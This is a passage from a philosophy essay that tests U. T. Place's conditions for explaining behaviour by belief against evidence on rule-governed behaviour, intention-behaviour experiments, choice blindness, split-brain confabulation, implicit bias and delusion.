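This affects how we should understand the third condition, that Ruth would not have gone if she had not been disposed to say that the train was cancelled. We naturally imagine that she never heard the news, in which case she would have stayed in bed. On this reading, the condition is met even if her disposition to speak and her going only share a common cause. Philosophers call the reading "backtracking", because we reason back from a missing effect to a missing cause. On a stricter reading, we remove only the disposition to speak and keep everything else about Ruth the same. If there is a common cause, the condition then fails, because she would still have gone.

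Place's wording of the condition allows either reading. On the backtracking reading, Ruth's disposition to speak may be only a reliable sign of whatever moved her, which might also move a creature that has no words. The stricter reading is the only one that gives language a role in producing the act.

Place could have replied that the disposition isn't a separate part of Ruth that anyone could remove. He held that we can explain what a thing does by the dispositions of the whole or by the workings of its parts, and that the two explanations complement each other. Nobody can remove a pane's brittleness without changing the bonds in the glass, and perhaps nobody could remove Ruth's readiness to speak without altering the trace. This may be right, but a brain is less uniform than a pane of glass, and getting out of bed may not need all the parts that talking uses. Whether Ruth's getting up depends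 on those parts is a factual question.

It is also hard in practice to test whether what Ruth would say affects what she does. The behaviour analysts Hayes and Brownstein (1986) argued in *Mentalism, Behavior-Behavior Relations, and a Behavior-Analytic View of the Purposes of Science* that something may accompany behaviour by coincidence, and that we confirm it as a cause only by changing it and seeing the behaviour change. But an experimenter can't change a person's behaviour directly. He can change only things outside it, such as what she hears or what she earns. Ruth's talking and her train-catching are both behaviour, so he can alter what she would say only through her surroundings, and whatever he changes there may affect her train-catching in some other way.

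### Rules and consequences

Skinner drew a distinction for cases like Ruth's. Suppose a door sticks. One person has learned from opening it many times how hard to pull. Another, on her first visit, pulls hard because she is following a notice on the door. Skinner called the first person's behaviour contingency-shaped, because past consequences formed it, and the visitor's rule-governed, because the notice controls it.

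An onlooker might see no difference between them. In his essay on problem solving, reprinted as chapter 6 of *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Skinner made the same point about laboratory work. Experimenters often save time by telling people how the equipment works, and these people may behave like others who learned this by using it. But different things control what the two groups do, so a change such as a dose of a drug may affect them differently.

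In *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Skinner treats a rule as one more object in the environment, with no special power. It works as a signal because of the consequences that have followed responses to it. Critics within behaviour analysis have called his distinction between rule-governed and contingency-shaped behaviour spurious, arguing that his theory provides no basis for it. But the two differ in practice. A visitor who pulls a door hard because she was told it sticks can stop as soon as someone says a carpenter has mended it, while a habitual user who learned to pull hard from experience may keep doing so the first few times.

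Place thought this distinction was perhaps Skinner's most important contribution to the theory of behaviour. On his reading, Skinner accepted the obvious fact that beliefs control much of what people do, and was redescribing it. When Ruth acts on what she believes about the trains, a formula such as "If I wait for the 7.20, I'll be late" controls what she does. This helps to explain how she could catch a train she had never caught before. No past consequence had strengthened that act, but a sentence could state what would follow from it.

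So Place's third condition comes close to requiring that the behaviour be rule-governed. Like the woman who carries her umbrella every day because it hangs on her bag, the person who uses the door out of habit may fail this condition, however well she could describe what she does.

### Students who wrote about two buttons

To find out whether words or consequences control behaviour, an experimenter has to put them in conflict. Catania, Matthews and Shimoff (1982) did this in *Instructed Versus Shaped Human Verbal Behavior* with undergraduates who pressed two buttons for points they could exchange for money. One button gave points after an unpredictable number of presses, so fast pressing earned more. The other gave points for the first press after an unpredictable interval, so fast pressing earned very little extra.

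Every so often the experimenters interrupted the task and had the students complete sentences about how to earn points with each button. They shaped some students' answers by awarding extra points as the answers came closer to a target, such as "press fast" or "press slowly", which was not necessarily good advice. They told other students what to write.

When Catania and colleagues had shaped students' written answers about how to press a button, the students' pressing followed what they wrote. Students who had come to write that they should press slowly tended to do so, even if pressing fast would have earned them more. When the researchers had dictated the answers instead, sometimes the answers controlled the pressing, sometimes the pressing controlled the answers, and sometimes neither affected the other.

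This is probably about as close as anyone will come to changing Ruth's words without changing the timetable. The experimenters kept the rewards for pressing the same but rewarded different sentences, and the pressing changed. For the students with shaped answers, it is hard to argue that the pressing came first and the words merely described it.

But the writing and the pressing could still have a common cause. A student who earns points for writing "press slowly" has some reason to think that the experimenters, who presumably know how the buttons work, consider slow pressing correct. If she draws that conclusion, it could lead her both to write the sentence again and to press slowly. A student who copies down a sentence because someone told her to has less reason to believe it, which would explain why her pressing so often didn't match it.

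Place might have said that dictated sentences don't count because they don't reveal what the student is disposed to assert, and that seems fair. But the other students' sentences may not count either, since they were paid for particular answers and Place defined belief by what people would assert when they have no motive to deceive. The experiment does show that getting an adult to produce a sentence is not enough to control what she does, and that how she came to produce it matters.

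The content of the sentence matters too. Matthews, Catania and Shimoff (1985), in *Effects of Uninstructed Verbal Behavior on Nonverbal Responding*, used the same kind of task to compare sentences about how to press with sentences about how the buttons paid out. Sentences about how to press controlled the pressing more reliably. A student could correctly write that a button paid according to the number of presses and not go on to conclude that she should press it fast. Davidson had made the same point about reasons in general: people no more act on every reason they have than they draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. (Catania, Lowe and Horne (1990), in *Nonverbal behavior correlated with the shaped verbal behavior of children*, adapted the task for children under six.)

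### Changing what people intend

Health psychologists have studied more ordinary decisions than pressing buttons for points, usually by asking adults how strongly they intend to exercise, eat better or attend a screening, and later finding out what they did. In *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) drew together six earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies). Across 465 studies, the average correlation between intention and later behaviour was .42, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. An intention score therefore accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in what people do.

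Sheeran and Webb (2016) pointed out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that a correlation of this kind doesn't tell us how much behaviour would change if somebody changed the intention. For *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) had already found 47 experimental tests of this question. In each, researchers randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group, then compared what the two groups did.

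The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36, measured in *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75 per cent of the comparison group on intention, but higher than only about 64 per cent on behaviour.

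Conner and Norman report that, in the same meta-analysis, treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of .57 between the two effects. In 15 other experiments, the treatment hardly changed intentions (0.07), and behaviour changed by 0.20. This is significantly less than 0.36, as we would expect if intentions matter. The change in behaviour also suggests that such treatments can work in other ways, for example by making people more confident that they can do what they are being asked to do.

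Later meta-analyses have found the same shortfall, but they disagree about its size:

| Meta-analysis | Experiments | Behaviour studied | Change in intention (*d*) | Change in behaviour (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, 2006 | 47 | Various | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, 2012 | 11 | Physical activity | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues, 2016 | 25 | Physical activity or healthy eating | 0.64 | 0.41 |

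In these experiments, researchers usually measure an intention by what people say they intend, which is what Place's second condition is about. When researchers try to change adults' minds, what the adults say they will do and what they then do shift together. This supports the third condition on its backtracking reading but not on the stricter reading, because nobody changed the statements alone. For example, a leaflet that makes people want to exercise could change both what they say and what they do without the first causing the second.

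Some researchers have come a little closer by only asking a question. Conner and Norman describe studies in which asking people how much they would regret not acting altered how well their intentions predicted changes in their use of a sports centre or their attendance at cervical screening. Answering the question involves putting something into words, but it also makes people think, so these studies don't isolate the effect of the words either.

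Part of the gap between intention and behaviour exists because people change their minds. In a 2007 study by Conner and Gaston Godin, which Conner and Norman cite, intentions correlated .60 with behaviour among people whose intentions were relatively stable, and .27 among those whose intentions were less stable. This is why asking Ruth on the platform was better than relying on what she told her husband on Sunday. But .60 is still well short of a perfect correlation. Even on the day itself, some people would sincerely say they intend to go for a run and then stay at home.

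## Adults who give the wrong reason for what they did

Someone can also do exactly what she said she would do and be wrong about why. Suppose Ruth sincerely tells a colleague that she caught the 6.52 because the railway had cancelled the 7.20. Place's second condition depends only on whether she would say this. His third depends on whether she would have gone anyway if she had not been disposed to say it, and she may not be a reliable judge of that. Psychologists have tested such explanations by arranging to know something about the cause of a person's act that she doesn't, and then asking her why she did it.

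### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known of these experiments. Interviewers in a shop, pretending to run a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked why, people talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the pair's position on the table. When the interviewers asked directly whether the position could have influenced them, almost everyone denied it.

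No real difference in quality can explain this preference, so something connected with position must, but this conclusion applies only to the group as a whole. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 people would still have picked the right-most pair, and we can't identify those 13 from the results. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that some people may have denied the influence of position because they didn't want to look silly.

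A more serious difficulty is that a false belief can still be a person's real reason. A shopper choosing among identical pairs of stockings is wrong to think the last pair is sheerer, but she may well have picked it because she thought so. Smith and Miller first made this reply in 1978, and Newell and Shanks developed it in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). People usually examine such goods one at a time from left to right. If a shopper prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before, she will end up with the last. She is then right to say that she went by quality, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, since we wouldn't say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced him.

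If this is what happened, the shopper meets Place's third condition, since she would not have picked the last pair if she had not been ready to say that it was the best. If she instead pointed to the last pair because it was in her hand, and only then found something to admire in it, she fails the condition. Nobody asked her what she thought of each pair before she chose, which could have shown which account is right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, makes the related complaint that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing why the comparison favoured the last pair.

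### Crediting something that made no difference

People who name a cause that had no effect are harder to defend. Nisbett and Wilson retell an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold both at once. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked past, and they typically began building a pendulum within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. Maier had first given some of them a different hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he knew from other trials did not help. Everyone who saw both hints credited the useless one and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

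Maier compared people who saw each hint with people who did not, which is good evidence that his participants were wrong about the cause. But he asked them how an idea came to them, and having an idea isn't something people do for a reason. A man can be wrong about where he got the idea of a pendulum and still know that he swung the cord to reach it.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who seem to be looking inward are judging what would be a plausible cause. If we ask a man why he enjoyed a party, he says he liked the people there. He bases this answer on why people generally enjoy parties, and only has to check that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

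If this is right, outsiders should be able to explain a person's judgements as well as she can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a file on an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and said how each detail had affected their judgements. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgements. For judgements of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated .94 with the actual effects of the details, and the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. For how much the readers liked her, their accounts correlated −.31 with the actual effects, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which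 a person's report counts as showing awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

The test is a good one, but this experiment made it hard to pass. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so to say how the spilled coffee had affected her opinion, she had to estimate what she would have thought of the applicant without the spill. Each correlation was also calculated from only five details, which makes the low ones imprecise.

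Newell and Shanks cite three later studies in which people explained their own responses more accurately than observers could. They also describe an experiment in which family doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. The researchers calculated from these decisions how much weight each doctor had given to cholesterol, age and 11 other factors. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of such weights and picked the three that looked most like his or her own. The doctor's own chart was among the three 48 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, which suggests that the doctors knew something about how they had decided, but not a great deal.

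*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct recent test. In five studies, people chose between options that differed in several respects, as rental homes do, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers fitted computational models to the choices to work out how each person had actually made them. The accuracy of people's descriptions varied a lot, but many people were highly accurate, and more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. People also described their own choices more accurately than well-informed outsiders did, which is the evidence Nisbett and Wilson had asked for.

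These results don't contradict the stockings study. Someone choosing a flat can attend to the rent and the number of rooms, and she will probably know if these sway her. People choosing between identical stockings have no such differences to notice. But even if the flat-hunter correctly says that she went mainly by rent, her weighing of the rents may have caused both her choices and her report.

### Defending a face one did not choose

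Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to observe people giving a false reason for a choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

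Two people noticed the trick because the experimenter made a mistake. The other 118 faced 354 switches and noticed 46 of them at the time, or 13 per cent. Including every switch they identified after the experimenters explained the trick, they detected no more than 26 per cent. People noticed somewhat more switches when they took longer to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

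People who didn't notice generally explained their "choice". Independent raters judged these explanations to be as detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces people really had chosen. Some people gave as their reason a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman.

The man who cited dark hair had originally chosen a blonde, so his stated reason was false, whereas the stockings study could not show this about any particular shopper. Other explanations, such as a nice nose, were too vague to disprove because they could have applied to either face. A few fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised a woman's smile although the woman in the photograph now on view looked solemn. These people were apparently still giving their original reason.

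The invented reasons sounded just like the rest, but that doesn't show that people invent their ordinary reasons too, a possibility Johansson and colleagues raised as a "radical reading". False memories often sound like true ones, and that doesn't show that all memories are false.

The experiment also bears on Place's second condition. When the man pointed to the blonde, he would not have said that he liked her dark hair. He became disposed to say it a few seconds later, after someone handed him the wrong photograph. So a sincere answer given straight after an act may not even match what the person would have said while acting.

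### People who noticed and said nothing

All this assumes that people meant what they said. Moore and Haggard objected in 2006 that some might have noticed the switch and kept quiet. Hall, Johansson and colleagues replied in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), and presented their method as a way to resume the research that Nisbett and Wilson had begun. Johansson had already told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment ruled out reluctance to speak up. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent were sure that they would notice such a switch if anyone tried it on them.

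In December 2025 Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues published much stronger evidence for the objection in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They moved the task to a computer, switched eight pictures out of 30, and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 185 of the 328 switches at the time. When asked later to pick out the switched pairs, they identified 115 of the 138 they had let pass. Their pupils widened at the switched pictures whether or not they reported the switch.

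Ten of the 41 never mentioned a switch during the task. Nine of these said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten said that they had made up reasons for them. These people were playing along, not mistaken about themselves, so by Place's definition their answers don't show what they believed.

The evidence is weaker with faces. In a second experiment, 23 people later identified only 20 of the 68 switches they hadn't reported at the time, and on average each also wrongly picked out about two unswitched pairs. Their pupils still widened at the switches they never reported. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people had noticed, but pupils can respond to a mismatch that the person couldn't describe. Grassi and colleagues also accept that people may stay silent for different reasons in a card trick, where they can't blame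 a wrong key or a faulty program.

Politeness does not seem to explain the whole effect. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people missed false feedback about their choices even when the instructions told them to look for it. Johansson's 13 per cent probably understates how many people noticed, but a fair number were probably fooled.

Some people may also have changed their minds. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, compare two interpretations of the effect, and on one of them the person is mistaken about her choice. But a man who had barely preferred the blonde might see the other photograph in his hand and decide that he liked the dark hair after all. He would then be giving a real reason for his new preference, but not the reason he pointed to the blonde.

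### Asking how instead of why

Careful questioning can make people much better at catching the switch. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students. For two of the three switches, they asked, as usual, why the student had chosen this face. For the other, they put the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before turning it over. The interviewer asked the student to go back to the moment of seeing the two pictures and describe what he looked at first, how he looked at it, and what happened next, but she never asked why he had chosen the face.

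Students detected 20 of 25 switches after this interview and 16 of 48 without it, counting those they noticed at once or later. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with help.

The first half of that conclusion agrees with Nisbett and Wilson, and the second half goes beyond the results. A student who has spent half an hour recalling a face will naturally notice when somebody shows him a different one. This shows that he remembers what he chose, but not that he has correctly described what made him choose it, because the researchers had no independent record of that to compare with his description. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been switched, though the researchers checked the transcripts to make sure she had given nothing away about the faces.

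The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people accurately report what they were attending to during a task, especially if they speak while doing it or immediately afterwards. Someone adding 47 and 38 aloud can tell us that she is carrying the one, but not how she knew that seven and eight make fifteen. If we insist on an answer, she will have to guess. People are likely to guess in the same way when asked a "why" question about something they never attended to.

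This account fits most of the evidence on both sides. A shopper has no reason to attend to the position of the stockings, but a tenant can hardly avoid attending to the rent. The account also leaves less disagreement than the papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed that people might do better if an experimenter interrupted them mid-decision and told them to watch their own thinking. They denied that people could ordinarily answer accurately, even a few seconds after deciding.

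Newell and Shanks went further and concluded that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influence on decisions in the areas they reviewed. They argued that many researchers had questioned participants too late, or had asked about something that was not directly relevant to the decision. Their criticism of the stockings study is persuasive, but it shows only that the shoppers may have known their reasons.

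### The shovel and the chicken shed

No interview could correct one man's mistake about why he acted as he did. Surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain, and the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga tested what each half could do alone. Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* describes how a picture of a chicken's foot reached only the left hemisphere and a picture of a snowy scene only the right. The man then had to point to matching cards, which he could see with both hemispheres. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and to a shovel with his left.

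When Gazzaniga asked him why, the man answered that he had matched the chicken to the claw, and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed", according to Gazzaniga's summary on a page of The Planetary Society. His explanation for the chicken was correct, but his explanation for the shovel had to be false because, as W. W. Norton's *The Hemispheres Work Together With Some Specialization* explains, only the left hemisphere could produce speech, and no information about the snow had reached it.

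Gazzaniga controlled what each hemisphere received, so he knew why the left hand chose the shovel, and he knew that this cause could not have prompted the man's explanation. In the stocking and face studies, whatever caused the person's choice might also have made her ready to give her reason. The man's explanation, however, probably came from seeing his own hand on the shovel. His left hand would presumably have pointed to the same card even if he had been unable to say anything about chicken sheds. The third condition therefore fails even on its lenient reading, which requires only that the words and the act share a cause.

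Gazzaniga concluded that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that constantly generates explanations for what we do. One patient can't establish that. If the man's brain had been undivided, information about the snow would normally have reached the parts that produce speech, and he could have said that the shovel was for clearing it. But his case does show that someone can give a sensible, fluent and apparently sincere reason without any access to the real one, and can give it alongside a true one.

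When Ruth tells her colleague about the cancelled train, her sincerity is enough to meet Place's second condition, provided she would have said the same on the platform, but it doesn't settle whether the third is met. Her answer is fairly good evidence, because people pay attention to cancelled trains when they plan a journey, but anyone who had seen the timetable could have given the same answer. The colleague could test it by finding out which train she catches when the 7.20 is running. If she takes the 6.52 on those mornings too, the cancellation probably wasn't why she got up early, even if she sincerely says it was.

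## People whose conduct contradicts what they say they believe

Sigmund Freud treated a woman of about thirty who, several times a day, ran into the next room, stood beside a table, rang for the maid, sent her on a trivial errand and ran back. When he asked her why, she said she didn't know. One day she remembered that her husband had been impotent on their wedding night. The next morning he had poured red ink on the sheet to save face in front of the maid, but in the wrong place. The tablecloth in the next room had a large stain, and the woman always stood where the maid would have to notice it. Freud concluded that she was trying to show that her husband had nothing to be ashamed of.

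The woman could talk, so she met the first condition. But until she remembered, she would not have said that she wanted to clear her husband's name, so Freud's explanation failed the second. Place discussed such cases only in general terms. He held that when an otherwise intelligent adult persistently behaves irrationally, we can go on explaining it by her beliefs and wants only if we suppose that she has an unconscious mind. This mind, which he called a fiction, would say everything that she doesn't, "if it could control the organs of speech".

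Place accepted that people can hold beliefs they never think about, as long as they would agree with them if asked. *A cognitive account of belief*, a 2015 article, points out that most beliefs are probably unconscious and quite mundane, such as the belief that one's actions can affect the future. Anyone would agree with that if asked. Place objected to cases like that of Freud's patient, who would not have agreed with the belief in question.

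Place had also accused people who credit dogs with beliefs of inventing a speaker. Unlike a dog, a patient can answer questions, and Freud's patient eventually made the connection herself. That is some evidence for the connection, but people also accept plausible but false explanations of what they have done. Her later answer also doesn't show what she would have said while standing at the table.

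Place later went further. In *Behaviorism as an Ethnomethodological Experiment* (2000), he called it a social convention that people are rational agents, whose consistent beliefs and desires control what they do. He thought this convention also had a "fictional character" that made it unsuitable for science. If he was right, people use one fiction, the unconscious mind, to preserve another, the rational agent, when someone's conduct contradicts what they say.

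### What unconscious beliefs predict

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend unconscious beliefs by what they explain and predict, much as physicists accepted atoms long before anyone could see one. They discuss a mother who insists that her son doesn't smoke marijuana but feels dread when he comes home late with red eyes, and who is very critical of a friend whose child smokes it. On their account, she believes both that her son smokes and that he doesn't. Thinking about teenagers and marijuana activates both beliefs, and she relieves the discomfort of the clash by condemning her friend.

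This explains her harshness as well as her dread, but the case is imaginary. For evidence, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum turn to experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people spend a long time turning knobs, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was fun. Those paid $1 later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so people paid $1 could keep thinking well of themselves only by deciding that they had told the truth.

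Nobody in the experiment would have described this reasoning. But the beliefs it starts from are that the task was dull, that they told someone otherwise and that they are decent people, and most of them would have admitted to all three. So this is better evidence for unconscious reasoning than for beliefs that people sincerely deny. (The theory has had trouble too. It predicts that people who argue against their own opinions will change their minds more if they were free to refuse, but a replication in 39 laboratories, published in 2024, did not find this.)

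Experiments on people with amnesia come closer to what Freud needed. People who choose between two things they like about equally tend to rank the chosen one higher afterwards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that this also happens in patients who can't form new conscious memories, and so couldn't say which one they had chosen. But Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that the change in ranking may be partly an illusion. If someone ranks two records sixth and seventh, the one she takes home is probably the one she slightly prefers, so it would tend to rise in a second ranking even if choosing it hadn't changed how much she liked it.

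None of this shows that Freud was right about the tablecloth. But if an unconscious belief did predict what people went on to do, calling it a fiction would be a weak objection. The objection would be strong only if a report of someone's belief had to repeat what that person says.

### Juliet and her students

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Eric Schwitzgebel imagined a white American philosophy professor called Juliet. She has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and often argues, sincerely, that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them says something clever, and her bias affects her grading. When she helps to hire an office manager, a black applicant has to do more to convince her. She may know all this and try to correct it, but she can't be on guard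 all the time, and her efforts sometimes come across as condescending.

If we explain Juliet's grading by a belief that black people are less intelligent, the second condition fails, because she would sincerely deny believing this. But she would say that this essay deserves a B, or that this applicant didn't seem very sharp, so each decision may have an explanation that Place could accept. These explanations leave out why so many of her low opinions are of black people.

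Place could have said that Juliet's reactions follow this pattern because they are contingency-shaped, like a habit. That explanation doesn't assume an unconscious mind, but it is incomplete until someone identifies the experiences that formed the reactions.

It is hard to say how many people are like Juliet. Schwitzgebel presumed that she would show bias on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort faces together with positive or negative words. But New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) carried a report on an analysis in which the test predicted behaviour rather weakly, and no better than asking people directly did. So someone can show bias on the test without behaving like Juliet, as Schwitzgebel allowed.

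### What Juliet believes

On Place's view, Juliet believes that the races are equal, because she sincerely says so. Schwitzgebel reads Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler as reaching the same conclusion. Zimmerman discusses a man who absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to where the bin used to be. We wouldn't call him ignorant or try to persuade him that the bin has moved. Gendler argues that beliefs respond to evidence, while habits change only with practice.

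Schwitzgebel thinks this contrast is too sharp. Someone who learns that "LOL" doesn't mean "lots of love" may react differently to the next message without stopping to think. Many liberals might go on asserting racial equality for some time even if good evidence against it appeared. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne identifies another motive for siding with what people say, the idea that only language and conscious thought are intelligent enough to involve beliefs. But a logic teacher often spots a fallacy in a student's homework before putting it into words.

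David Hunter's view favours judging Juliet's beliefs by her conduct. He holds that believing something means being disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true. A black student deciding whether to take Juliet's class has good reason to agree with him that she believes what her grading suggests. However, Juliet also argues for equality and is appalled by open racism, and Hunter's definition gives no reason to ignore this, since these are also ways of acting and reacting.

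Her belief may change with the situation, as Darrell Rowbottom has proposed for similar cases, but this leaves unclear what she believes while mowing the lawn and thinking about neither students nor race. She could also undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

Schwitzgebel argues that Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are equal. He compares her to a computer that crashes only after it has printed something. It is stable enough to lend to a child who wants to play games, but not to a friend who needs to print her dissertation. Once we know when it crashes, we learn nothing more by asking whether it is really stable. Similarly, "she believes in equality" is a good answer for someone organising a debate but a bad one for the student choosing a class.

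The third condition fits this answer well because it applies to one act at a time. Juliet's readiness to say that the races are equal may be why she signs a petition, if she would not have signed without it, but make no difference to how she grades. Place could explain the petition by her belief and the grades by something else, without deciding how fully she believes that the races are equal.

In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel also gives a practical reason for considering conduct when deciding what someone believes. If sincerely saying something were enough for believing it, people could too easily regard themselves as free of prejudice. This is a good reason to pay attention to how we act, but it is not new evidence about Juliet's mind.

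### A glass floor over the Grand Canyon

"Alief" is Gendler's term for whatever opposes Juliet's belief. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, describes visitors to a glass walkway about 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. They must believe it will hold them, or they would never step onto it, but they still feel dizzy and want to retreat. She says they "alieve" that they are in danger. In an alief, the way something looks sets off a feeling and an impulse to act by association. Unlike Ruth's belief about the trains, an alief doesn't need to combine with a desire to lead to action.

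Gendler argues that neither doubt nor forgetfulness explains the visitors' trouble. A man who shrieks at the slime in a horror film doesn't leave the cinema feeling lucky that it stayed on the screen, which suggests he never doubted that it would. Gendler once borrowed cash because she had left her wallet at home, then searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. She was telling her friend about the missing wallet as she searched, so she hadn't forgotten that it was at home.

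In *Alief in Action (and Reaction)*, Gendler (2008) defined an alief roughly as an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way. Place could have accepted this, since describing such a tendency doesn't require quoting anyone. He could have used it to explain the visitors' dizziness without giving them an unconscious mind that says the glass will break.

Juliet is harder to fit into this scheme. Gendler's evidence that the visitors believe they are safe includes what they would assert, how they would bet and how they behave overall. This evidence is consistent for the visitors but mixed for Juliet, who would assert equality and then bet on the white applicant. Schwitzgebel accepts that someone trembling on a glass floor believes it is solid, because so little of what that person thinks and does conflicts with the belief.

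Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss also object that an alief is hard to distinguish from an irrational belief if it explains intentional actions, such as grading an essay. If it is very different from a belief, what it explains no longer looks like an intentional action and may be more like flinching from a glass floor, which may not be intentional.

### Two sentences in separate stores

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that Juliet believes both that the races are equal and that they aren't. Like Fodor, they think of beliefs as inner sentences, but they add that the mind keeps these in separate stores, so two beliefs can conflict for years without being compared. For example, the philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that it was parallel to the railway, and that the railway ran east to west. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that in someone like Juliet,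 only the egalitarian belief guides speech and conscious planning, while the racist one guides low-level behaviour such as crossing the street to avoid someone. Place's phrase about the organs of speech would then be almost literally true, because the racist belief would exist but have no access to them.

They also attack the view, shared by Schwitzgebel and Place, that beliefs are dispositions. A brittle glass doesn't break until something hits it, and they argue that a disposition to act likewise does nothing until some mental event occurs, such as the activation of a stored representation. Place's account of causes offers an answer, since the event could be as ordinary as an alarm clock going off and the disposition would still be a cause if Ruth would have stayed in bed without it.

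Their example of sorting cards is harder to answer. People told to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although both groups should end up with the same pile. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by the extra "not" in the second group's representation of the task. Place could at least distinguish the groups, because they received different instructions and would describe the task differently. But that doesn't explain why the second group is slower, and the explanation might involve the kind of representation Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose.

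Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, replied that something inside extraverts must explain why they are outgoing, but nobody concludes that being an extravert means having an internal switch set to "E". Every belief may or may not have a stored sentence behind it, and he sees no need to include one in the definition of belief. Even if Juliet has two contradictory representations, he would deny that she has two contradictory beliefs.

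In a later paper, *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel asked which representations are supposed to explain behaviour. When a woman goes to the fridge for a beer, her mind might have retrieved "there is beer in the fridge", "there is beer in the fridge door" or "there are at least three bottles in there". He doubts that there is always a fact about which one it retrieved. Similarly, someone who believes that there are eight planets seems to believe that there are fewer than 127, but has probably never stored that sentence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that we can often find out which beliefs are stored by timing people, because retrieving a stored belief usually takes less time than working out a new one.

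That is a sensible test for planets, but nobody has used it to find a racist sentence in the mind of someone like Juliet. Her surprise at a clever remark is evidence of a bias, though whether that bias takes the form of a sentence is unknown until someone applies the test.

### Generals who did the chores

Some people with delusions, by contrast, sincerely assert something extraordinary but don't act on it. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler wrote in 1911 that patients who thought they were emperors or popes mostly did ordinary work, and that none of his "generals" had ever tried to act like one. A man with the Capgras delusion may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife, yet go on living with the supposed impostor and never ask the police to look for his wife.

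By Place's definition, Bleuler's general believes that he is a general, since he says so and means it. But that belief explains nothing about what he is doing when he sweeps the floor. A belief can therefore satisfy Place's definition and still fail his third condition for explaining behaviour for nearly everything the believer does.

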